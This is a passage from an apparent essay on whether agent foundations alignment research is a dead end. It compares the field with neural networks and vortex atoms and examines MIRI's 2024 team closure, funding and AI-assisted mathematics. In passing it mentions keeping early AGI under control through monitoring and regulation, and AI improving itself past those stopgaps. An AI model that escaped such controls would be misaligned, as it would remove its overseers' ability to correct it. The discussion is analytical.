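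Neural network research came back in the mid-1980s, after David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, starting from the output and going backwards. A 1985 meeting on neural networks had 60 participants, and the first large international conference, in 1987, had 1,500. At a meeting in 1986, nobody recognized Widrow until a speaker cited Widrow's work from 1963 and Widrow raised a hand.

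In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the delay in neural networks' success mainly to hardware. On this account, most of the algorithms were ready decades before they worked well. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, and training deep networks became practical only when researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

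Hooker dates the first invention of backpropagation to 1963. If that's right, Widrow's group was still looking for the missing rule after a version of it had been invented. Insiders know much more about what they have tried than about what people in other fields have found.

The hardware explanation is hard to apply to agent foundations. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers, the architecture of most language models, could lead researchers to neglect designs that might turn out better. That may help explain why so much alignment research is about transformers. But proving theorems about agents doesn't require special chips. Anyone who hopes that agent foundations will return as neural networks did should be able to say what the field lacks. It may be a mathematical idea, but that is difficult to test.

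Declining programmes also nearly always have defenders who ask for more time. Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the Office of Naval Research in those years, told Olazaran that he constantly heard from scientists who said they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. In his experience, a funding programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in its first few years.

### The vortex atom

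Physicists abandoned the vortex atom too, and they were right to. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a ring-shaped vortex in a frictionless fluid can never be created or destroyed. In January 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, watched a colleague produce smoke rings and thought that atoms might be permanent vortex rings in a perfect fluid that filled all of space. Different elements would be different arrangements of rings. A sodium atom, for example, might be two linked rings whose vibrations produced the pair of yellow lines in its spectrum.

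Mathematicians and physicists, most of them British, studied vortices vigorously for two decades (Falconer 2019, *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*). The mathematics was beautiful, and the vortex theory of the atom was meant to explain everything with one substance and its motion, but it didn't produce those explanations. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh 2002) traces the theory's repeated difficulties.

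Gravity was the worst problem. In 1876 one of the theory's main supporters wrote that physicists would have to reject it at once if it could not explain gravity. The most serious attempt at an explanation also implied a kind of negative matter that would repel ordinary matter.

The theory also had trouble with heat. A vortex ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, which helped explain why elements have complicated spectra. But James Clerk Maxwell pointed out that in a gas of such atoms, the energy of motion would drain into those same vibrations, and the gas would absorb heat without limit.

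Supporters of the vortex theory could always try another version of it. In 1896 the physicist George Francis FitzGerald reviewed the failures of thin vortex rings and proposed studying thick rings, spherical vortices and worm-shaped ones. No experiment refuted the theory, and Kragh concludes that none could have, because it was so flexible. Most researchers, including Thomson, had given up on it by about 1890, worn down by the lack of progress, in what Kragh calls "abandonment by exhaustion".

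Block defended perceptrons and FitzGerald defended vortex atoms with nearly the same argument. Both admitted that the simple version had failed, and pointed to richer versions that nobody had explored because the mathematics was too hard. Block turned out to be right and FitzGerald wrong, but counting the people still working on perceptrons in 1970 or on vortex atoms in 1896 wouldn't have shown who was right.

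The vortex atom theory failed in its aim of explaining matter. But the mathematical study of knots, which began partly as an attempt to classify vortex atoms, is now a large subject with uses in physics.

### Popular programmes, and the missing base rate

Anyone who treats decline as strong evidence of failure also has to treat popularity as strong evidence of success. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, an agenda's chance of being a dead end would fall from 70% to 25% if it kept its share. In 1880, this reasoning would have made a physicist confident in vortex atoms, which nearly everyone dropped about ten years later.

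A more recent example is string theory, in which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. It has attracted many physicists for decades, though no experiment has confirmed it. Kragh compares it directly with the vortex atom. Vortex theorists couldn't calculate the properties of a hydrogen atom, and string theorists haven't been able to calculate those of electrons and protons. In 1998 Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, spoke of optimistic moments when it seemed the theory's final form might turn up any day.

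String theory may be right, but the number of physicists working on it is poor evidence that it is, because they also have other reasons to work on it, such as the quality of the mathematics and the lack of an obvious rival. Researchers can also have other reasons to avoid a theory, so a small programme is poor evidence that the theory is wrong.

About half of the declining programmes in these cases came back, but the sample is too selective to show how often that happens in general. People tell the story of neural networks because they came back so spectacularly. Nobody writes the history of most programmes that shrink and stay small, so a list of memorable declines will contain far too many revivals. Someone arguing the opposite could just as easily compile a list of deserved failures.

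Hooker faces a similar problem with hardware. There are few data points, and it is hard to say whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines.

To get a real base rate, someone would have to list research programmes as they began to shrink, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then follow all of them. They would need to decide how long to wait for a recovery, and how to count cases like the vortex atom, which failed as physics but left useful mathematics behind. With a ten-year limit, a list made in 1969 would have recorded neural networks as a dead end. The choice of limit matters a lot for agent foundations, since MIRI closed its team only in 2024.

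## Why did MIRI close its agent foundations team, and were short timelines the reason?

MIRI's leaders said they closed the agent foundations team because they no longer expected it to produce significant results before powerful AI arrived. Most of the evidence supports that explanation, but it doesn't settle whether they had also lost confidence in the research. Their expectation depended on how fast the research was moving as well as on when powerful AI would arrive, and their estimate of the research's speed may have been a judgement of the research itself.

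In 2020, MIRI's executive director wrote that a research programme other than agent foundations had "largely failed". That statement is also easy to confuse with the closure.

### What failed in 2020

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it shifted its main focus to new projects that involved much more engineering, but it continued some agent foundations work.

MIRI kept most of the new work secret but described its aims in general terms. The researchers wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation, and parts of cognition that people could easily recognise as such when they looked inside the machine. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda and was executive director by 2020, hoped for practical foundations for an AI that people could align. These foundations were not meant to rely on gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting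 their weights to reduce errors. The 2017 push was therefore a search for another way to build AI, whereas agent foundations isn't tied to any design.

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's conclusion that the push had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

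Soares, who knew the project best, didn't know why the project had failed. The cause could have been "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory". These are close to three of the things people may mean when they say that agent foundations failed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the push, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue it.

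In the same statement, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which don't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its world. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one.

At least one reader still took the statement to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. A staff member replied that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 projects but was still pursuing agent foundations. The reader explained that they had used the term broadly, for any research into the basic nature of agency.

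In that broad sense, the failure of the 2017 push counts a little against agent foundations. Both programmes had the same leaders, and both depended on the hope that people could understand reasoning well enough to design it. If the push failed because of a flaw in its theory, agent foundations might share that flaw. But Soares thought MIRI might simply have run the project badly, in which case we learn very little about the theory.

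Soares did argue that alignment researchers have a deadline, so they should drop a project that is moving too slowly and work on something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. This reason for stopping came up again in 2024.

### The turn to policy

For the next two years, MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. During this period, a staff member wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, which seemed to include agent foundations. When a reader expressed surprise, the staff member explained that the research had produced results, but too slowly for Yudkowsky and Soares to think it would affect whether humanity survived. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had checked this explanation.

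In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would now prioritise policy and public communication over research. That April, Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

The pessimism came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2022 and 2023, which were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected. The hope came from politicians and the public, who took warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. This hope could have drawn MIRI away from research even if its timelines had stayed the same.

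In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought AGI was. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52. The respondents weren't necessarily the people who closed the team, but the poll gives a rough idea of how soon people at MIRI expected AGI.

MIRI could afford to keep the team. It held no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025 because donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021. In early 2024 it was hiring, and it planned to expand a new group working on the technical side of AI regulation from two people to between five and eight by the end of the year.

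MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members, including Garrabrant, would continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, rapid progress in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's original sponsors, increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided it was best to part ways.

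### Was time the real reason?

MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work", but organisations tend to be kind when they say goodbye. What people wrote elsewhere is more informative.

Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. Several people, including some at MIRI, had advised Demski to continue roughly the same research. They probably didn't think the research was a dead end, although they may have just been encouraging a colleague who had lost a job. Demski didn't say whether Soares or Yudkowsky was among them.

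The MIRI employee's description of the team as "a slam dunk at the time" is also evidence that the closure didn't reflect a general judgment against the research. The employee was willing to call other projects failures, writing in the same comment that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. But the employee may have thought the team was an excellent bet in 2015 and still considered it a poor one by 2024.

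The best evidence that short timelines weren't the only reason is an exchange about the June newsletter. A reader pointed out that the benefit of pausing AI is that people can use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't want to host research on the problems they would need to solve during the pause. A MIRI staff member answered that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, though the staff member considered its existence net positive. MIRI was still sponsoring some other alignment research and would probably sponsor more.

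Short timelines are bad for all slow research, so they can't fully explain why MIRI dropped agent foundations and kept other work. Its leaders must have ranked it below the work they kept, perhaps because they thought agent foundations was slower, less likely to succeed, or a worse fit for an organisation that now spent most of its time on policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares also thought everyone else was unlikely to succeed. By January 2024 they both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to their smarter successors. That belief rests on how hard the problem is, and it would still apply if AGI were 50 years away. But it covers experiments on language models as well as theorems about agents, so anyone who cites their judgment as evidence against theoretical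 alignment has to count it against empirical alignment too.

Others at MIRI disagreed with the strategy. One staff member argued in a footnote to the January announcement that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. This person wanted MIRI to do more experimental work, but also to use its experience of agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could help regulators.

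Demski suggests that MIRI's own methods may also have slowed the research. Most of its unpublished work in those years was secret by default, including programmes outside the 2017 push. Demski thought this secrecy slowed research significantly by removing the feedback that public work gets, but noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. There had always been an idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but Demski never found out what. If secrecy was a large part of the problem, the slow progress the leaders saw was partly due to how MIRI worked, and the same research might go faster elsewhere.

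The order of events suggests that short timelines mattered. Agent foundations stopped being MIRI's main focus in 2017, but MIRI kept the team for another seven years. It closed the team only after AI had advanced faster than some MIRI staff expected and policy work had started to look more promising. The closure is therefore some evidence that informed people had lost hope in agent foundations, but much weaker evidence than if MIRI had closed the team while expecting AGI in 50 years.

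### What a deadline does to a sound theory

A simple calculation shows how a shorter deadline can make research much less worth doing without making it less likely to be right. The calculation uses invented numbers, except for the nine years from MIRI's poll.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that agent foundations is sound, meaning that researchers would reach its goal if they had enough time. If it is sound, the time they need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. This means that they have the same chance of finishing in any given year, a little under 5%, if they haven't finished already. If it isn't sound, they never finish. With t years left before AGI, the chance of success is

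P(success) = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

With nine years left, a sound agenda has a 36% chance of finishing in time (1 − e^(−9/20)). The agenda has a 30% chance of being sound, so the chance that it is sound and finishes in time is about 11%.

| Years available | Chance the agenda is sound | Chance of success | Chance of success if the work has two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 23% | 24% |
| 9 | 30% | 11% | 7% |
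| 3 | 30% | 4% | 1% |

If someone's timelines fell from 30 years to three, their estimate of the chance of success would drop by more than four fifths, even if their opinion of the theory stayed the same.

The last column is probably more realistic. An exponential distribution allows for a lucky breakthrough in the first month, but theorists usually have to solve one problem before they can start on the next. If the work has two stages that take ten years each on average, the mean is still 20 years, but both stages are very unlikely to be finished within three years.

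Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes little difference to the result. If the time available also follows an exponential distribution, with a median of nine years, the chance of success in the simpler version rises from 11% to 12%, because occasional long delays help slightly more than occasional early arrivals hurt.

The calculation also treats success as all or nothing. If half a theory would be useful, a short deadline matters less than the table suggests.

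### When "too slow" is a verdict on the theory

A good objection to this calculation is that the 20 years are an estimate of tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of further work can be expected to bring. Someone who thinks the research will take a very long time is judging the research itself to be hard.

In the formula, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the time available to the average time needed. If the average time needed is 20 years, cutting the time available from 30 years to nine lowers the chance from 23% to 11%. If the time available stays at 30 years, raising the average time needed from 20 years to 67 lowers the chance by the same amount. So when MIRI's leaders say they have become pessimistic about results within the relevant timeframes, outsiders can't tell from this alone whether they changed their estimate of the time available or of the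 time needed.

In its newsletter, MIRI gave progress in AI as the reason, which suggests that it thought it had less time. But its leaders had also watched the team work for years without finishing, and that would have told them something about whether the agenda was sound. Suppose someone gave agent foundations a 30% chance of being sound in 2013. A sound agenda that needs 20 years on average has a 58% chance of being unfinished after 11 years, while an unsound one is certain to be unfinished. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was sound should have fallen to about 20% by 2024.

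People who expected faster progress should have become much more pessimistic. If they thought in 2013 that a sound agenda would take five years on average, they should have been down to about 5% by 2024. These updates depend on how long the work has gone on and what people expected of it, so they would be the same even if AGI were a century away.

So the objection is right that the closure is evidence about tractability. But an intractable agenda isn't necessarily a dead end. If an agenda would take 67 years on average, more time and effort would probably get it to its goal. The distinction stops mattering in practice if the estimate rises to 500 years, because no forecast that long is very reliable and nobody would fund the work. MIRI published no estimate of how long its agenda would take, so its leaders could have had 30 years in mind or 500.

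### If there is more time than MIRI expects

People who defend mathematical work on alignment often start by arguing that AI timelines are uncertain. In 2023 one defender called it premature to conclude that timelines were too short for agent foundations. If governments slow AI down, there will be more time than technical forecasts suggest. If they don't, every approach to alignment is less likely to succeed, so short timelines aren't a special reason to give up on theory.

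The second half of this argument is too favorable to theory. An experimental project might also have a 30% chance of being sound but take only two years on average. If the time available falls from 30 years to three, that project's chance of success drops from 30% to 23%, while agent foundations' chance drops from 23% to 4%. Short timelines are bad for both, but they are a good reason to prefer work that finishes quickly.

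The same defender also argued that aligning the first AGI wouldn't be the end of the problem, because methods that work on systems near the human level might not work on much more intelligent ones. If people keep the first systems under control through regulation, monitoring and partial alignment, theorists might get another decade or two, which is about as long as the agenda needs in the example. If so, the arrival of AGI is the wrong deadline for theory. But the argument assumes that those stopgaps would hold, and that AI wouldn't quickly improve itself past the point where they worked.

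Another argument was that people who are good at proving theorems about agents aren't necessarily good at training neural networks, so closing a theory team doesn't turn its members into equally good experimenters. Demski, for example, was advised to continue the same research. But MIRI could instead spend the money on other staff, whatever the theorists were good at.

Theory would be worth far more if governments halted AI development, as MIRI now wants them to. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a halt that gives researchers 30 years, and that otherwise they have three. The overall chance of success is then about 6%, and more than a third of that comes from the case where the halt happens. So the shorter someone's timelines are, the more their reasons for doing slow research depend on a halt.

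MIRI's decision looks odd from this point of view, as the reader who asked about the pause noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that humanity should use a pause to enhance human intelligence, and that the smarter people will do better theory. The reader anticipated this answer and argued that these people would presumably benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

That is a reasonable argument for keeping some theorists at work, but it doesn't show that MIRI had to employ them. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure, hoping that researchers would be ready if AI systems became able to help with theory. After talking to the team, the commenter decided it would be healthier for them to have their own institution than to stay in one that wasn't hopeful about their work, though whether they could pay for one is a separate question.

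### Could AI do the theory in time?

The AI progress that brings AGI closer might also speed up theoretical research. In the formula, if AI halves both the time available and the time needed, the chance of success does not change. The chance would rise if AI reduced the time needed by a larger factor than the time available.

AI has become very good at proving theorems. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, but points out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

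In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks AI has taken mathematics from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", according to Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Terence Tao*.

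Theoretical alignment researchers have found language models much less helpful. In March 2026, someone posted the question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* on the forum LessWrong. One researcher answered that a colleague tried at least once a day to hand some of their work to a language model. According to this researcher, the models were most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts the researchers needed. Occasionally a model could combine a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, the models were "almost always useless" and produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

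Anthropic and OpenAI then released stronger models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone asked in the replies to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* whether these had changed anything. One participant had seen no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Another was still testing both models and found them clearly better at things earlier models could already do. This participant said that coding had become dramatically faster even before Fable, but that the models were otherwise still mostly useful as a search engine. These are the impressions of a few people, and both companies have released better models since.

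The most likely explanation for the difference is that proving a theorem and finding the right definitions are different tasks. Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, so anyone could give it to an AI system, and a computer could check any proof it produced. Nobody can do the same with "what is an agent?", because there is no statement to prove until someone defines the term.

The shutdown button is a smaller example of the problem. An AI system might produce the impossibility proof that designers would like to have, and Lean could verify the proof, but not that the theorem's conditions describe what people want from a shutdown button. The theorem might be useless, even though true, if a researcher forgot to require that the agent leave the button working on any successor it builds.

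Researchers in the field already considered definitions the difficult part well before AI could prove hard theorems. In its 2020 statement, MIRI wrote that researchers often got stuck because they were looking at a problem the wrong way or had no simple formalism in which to test their intuitions. Demski wrote in 2024 that the main obstacle in AI safety was still confusion about concepts such as human values.

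Mathematicians describe something similar. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries were right, the proof took only a few pages. An AI system that wrote those pages would have saved very little of the work.

AI can do more than prove what people have already stated. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula in particle physics, which another OpenAI model then proved. The formula concerns collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, in a case where physicists had long assumed that the answer was zero. Finding a new relation between quantities is closer to finding the right definition than proving a given statement is, but physicists had already defined every quantity in this formula.

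AI has also started to help with theories of agency. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), written under Richard Ngo's mentorship, had substantial AI assistance with its mathematics. The post treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game, who can get stuck in a bad arrangement with each other even when their preferences are consistent over time. It defines new kinds of equilibrium by varying a standard test of whether a player could gain by changing a single move. This is a modest example, but the March answer suggested that AI could hardly help with this kind of work.

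Avigad (2026) argues in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that AI's success at proving theorems has distracted people from the broader ways it could help mathematics. One of these might be testing definitions. A definition is good partly because of what follows from it, and a researcher who can get proofs and counterexamples in an afternoon can try many more definitions than one who needs a month for each.

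Suppose that proofs would take 30% of the 20 years and finding definitions would take the rest. If AI made proofs instant and did nothing else, the average time needed would fall to 14 years, and the chance of success with nine years left would rise from 11% to 14%. If AI also halved the time spent finding definitions, the average would fall to seven years and the chance would rise to 22%, nearly as high as it was with 30 years and no AI. Most of the improvement comes from the faster work on definitions, where the evidence that AI helps is weakest.

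With only three years left, even this much help would raise the chance of success to just 10%. AI that is good at finding definitions would probably be good at other kinds of research too. The 2023 defender of mathematical work doubted that language models would help safety theorists more than they helped people trying to make AI more capable. If they help both equally, theorists could do far more research each year and still be no more likely to finish in time.

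## Did money, jobs and training draw researchers away?

MIRI had enough money to keep its agent foundations team, so a funding shortage didn't close it. But more than half of the fall in theory's share of research came before the closure, as newcomers chose other work. The courses, mentors, grants and jobs that newcomers need became easier to find in empirical alignment, which could have shrunk theory's share even if the theory was sound. But funders and teachers support what they think is promising, so a low opinion of theory among them could also have influenced newcomers' choices in this way.

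### MIRI's income rose while its agenda lost ground

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda. It wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other directions, and it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of the institute's budget. Its first grant had been small partly because it worried that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. Since then it had received a favourable review of MIRI's work. It had also made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less about how a large grant to MIRI would look.

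Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another grant in 2019, then $7.7 million over two years in 2020, the largest grant MIRI had ever received. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, this came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) expected to cover roughly 60% of its budget. The funding had changed far more than Open Philanthropy's stated opinion of the research. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee's combined judgements had set the amount.

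These grants supported MIRI as a whole. From 2017 the institute focused mainly on its engineering-heavy search for another way to build AI, so when it had the most money, its leaders put most of their effort into that search rather than agent foundations. This counts against the view that the research declined for lack of money. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work well and could have expanded it, but they preferred the other project. Their preference is weak evidence against agent foundations, although the other project failed.

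### What the theorists could raise afterwards

Money became a constraint once the team left MIRI. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the closure, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of the year's research time. After more than a month without a job, Demski had no grant and had opened a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly sum. A reader pointed out that matching a salary would take hundreds of supporters paying the highest amount then offered.

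Several former members also used a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), to apply for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on what to support. One person involved said they got only relatively small amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design. Together, these would pay two researchers $10,000 a month each for a year.

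Other theorists did better in the same round by applying under their own names.

| Recipient | Connection to theory | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Sam Eisenstat, formerly at MIRI | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 |
| AFFINE | Former MIRI researchers | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | Works with Wentworth | $230,000 |
| James Payor | Formerly at MIRI | $202,000 |
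| CORAL | Learning-theoretic agenda | $140,000 |

The six recipients got about $1.67 million in total. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the round's $34.3 million went to AI, or a little over $29 million. The six got just under 6% of that, and AFFINE, Eisenstat and CORAL alone got a little over 3%. The AI total includes policy groups and journalism, so theory's share of the research money was higher. Agent foundations had only 1.3% to 2.5% of the field's people in 2025, so its share of this funder's AI money was larger than its share of the people.

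The sums are still small by the standards of the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that one research lab raised about eighteen times the table's total and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 rounds, across all the causes it supports.

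Public money in Britain has gone to other kinds of theory. The AI Security Institute employs the theorists who work on asymptotic guarantees. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research, helped fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). The call offers up to $1 million per project for work on the risks from many AI agents with different owners. Both game theorists and researchers who run simulations might well apply.

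Independent researchers often depend on the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals. In 2023 the fund didn't know how much money it would have, and *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reports a temporary measure affecting roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard for funding. If some of those applicants gave up, that would be evidence about the fund's income, but almost none about their research.

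### What newcomers learn, and where they go next

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Kidd, who co-leads it, says its fellowships have supported 446 researchers. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a note by someone who funded another fellowship, estimates that about half of MATS's technical research is basic and half applied. That doesn't show that MATS supports much theory, because the basic half combines agent foundations with interpretability and evaluations, two areas with far more people.

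Many newcomers take an introductory course before applying to programs such as MATS. Someone who wrote an alternative course complained that BlueDot, which runs the standard one, had dropped its agent foundations module. Three fifths of the articles in BlueDot's short course on why alignment is difficult were about training language models with feedback from people or other AI systems. In a recent MATS application round, AI Safety Fundamentals, a course BlueDot developed, was the third most common route to applying, behind personal recommendations and posts on X.

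The people who dropped the module may have thought agent foundations was a poor use of students' time. That would be one judgement of its merit. If hundreds of students then go into interpretability without having encountered agent foundations, their choices add no further evidence about its merit, as in an information cascade.

The job market also pulls researchers away from agent foundations. By McAleese's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about ten times as many safety staff as all the agent foundations organisations. A newcomer who learns to train and test models can apply to an AI company if research grants run out, while one who learns to prove theorems about self-modifying agents has fewer potential employers.

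There are some theory fellowships, including one run by Dovetail. PIBBSS, which began by studying intelligence in biological and social systems, mainly supports what its funder calls "blue sky" research, some of it unlikely to succeed but possibly critical if alignment turns out to be very hard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.01 million for PIBBSS in 2025, but $994,000 of this was a pledge to match other donations.

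AFFINE now also runs a month-long seminar. Thirty people came to the first one, in the Czech Republic in 2026, where the mentors included Demski, Ngo and Kosoy. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but at first the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. *AFFINE*, a retrospective on the seminar, blames a field in which status and funding go to work that outsiders can easily assess, and most training programmes expect results within months. AFFINE asked donors to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months so that it could prepare the next seminar and look for money to run it.

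### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, who leads the natural abstractions work, turned this complaint into a general explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The main mechanism is selection. In Wentworth's example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people would use to check. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any problem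 that matters, but nobody can easily measure that, and Bob has results to show.

Small differences of this kind add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 newcomers start in theory and 80 in experimental work, and all must renew their funding every six months. At each review, 90% of the experimenters and 60% of the theorists have enough results to pass. After two years and four reviews, about 52 experimenters and fewer than 3 theorists remain, so theory's share has dropped from 20% to 5%. With a single review after two years, at the same pass rates, the share would have been 14%. In this example, asking for results every six months is enough to shrink theory's share, even if nobody thinks theory is a dead end.

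Wentworth admits that the easy problems might also be the right ones. But if people chose problems by how visible the progress was, they would have favoured the easy ones either way, so the falling share of agent foundations research would be poor evidence about which problems matter.

Selection doesn't explain why people avoid the hard problems from the start, so Wentworth adds a second mechanism. In his example, Carol also works on eliciting latent knowledge. She wonders whether anyone could solve it without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and flinches back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example on the grounds that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. A third mechanism works through the AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to build AGI first will tend to adopt whichever theory of alignment is most compatible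 with racing.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community. Physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they are more likely to recognise a tool from another field that might work. Wentworth blames the present shortage of such recruits on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because the clubs mostly recruit ordinary science and engineering undergraduates.

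That last claim is weak. Someone on the MATS side replied that only about 20% of its recent scholars were undergraduates, about half of those it accepts are working professionals, and student groups came last among its six main sources of applicants. The part about short-term funding has better support. In the replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*, one junior researcher described burning out on producing papers and said short grants had delayed the decision to stop. A defender of MATS argued that mentors and critical peers are very valuable to newcomers, but agreed that scholars shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. The defender wanted to give some of them one or two years without six-month deadlines.

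### Is the easy work the right work?

Several critics accept much of the description but reject the conclusion. One argued that theorists can't agree on what the hard problems are. Every list is different, and Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's. So most people who commit to "the hard part" must be wrong about what it is, and may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. This critic guessed that such stubbornness had done about as much harm as streetlighting. A later review of the essay said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems.

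Alice learned something real about tractability by failing, and she was right to move on, but she had tried for only a few months. Another reply objected that months of failure by one newcomer, or a few worst-case objections from theorists, don't prove that an approach is impossible. People sometimes stop at the first obstacle and conclude that a method can't work. The writer was defending debate and practical work on latent knowledge, but the point applies equally to agent foundations.

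The alignment researcher Leo Gao compared the theorists to the linguists and vision researchers who used to insist that neural networks learned only the surface of language and weren't real progress towards intelligence. That position became harder to hold as the networks improved. Gao also doubted that a field can recognise its important work at the time, because the paper on scaling laws, which described how language models improve with size, went almost unnoticed when it appeared. On this view, interpretability might turn out to be the approach that works or a dead end.

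Wentworth conceded in reply that interpretability has a healthier culture than most empirical alignment work, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as we seem to have. Interpretability was the largest new area in McAleese's count. If even Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers are looking in roughly the right place, then a good part of the growth that reduced theory's share was in worthwhile work.

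Not all theorists share Wentworth's view of the rest of the field, either. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that the essay praises, called blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment silly and research on debate vitally important.

Nobody in this exchange has data on what happened to the people who tried theory and left. One participant, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority did comfortable, easily assessed work. Another asked whether anyone really flinches as Carol does. A third replied that five years earlier people had openly said they did, because the real problems were too hard and they had to eat. These are impressions from people who had already taken a side.

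### Suddenly there was something to experiment on

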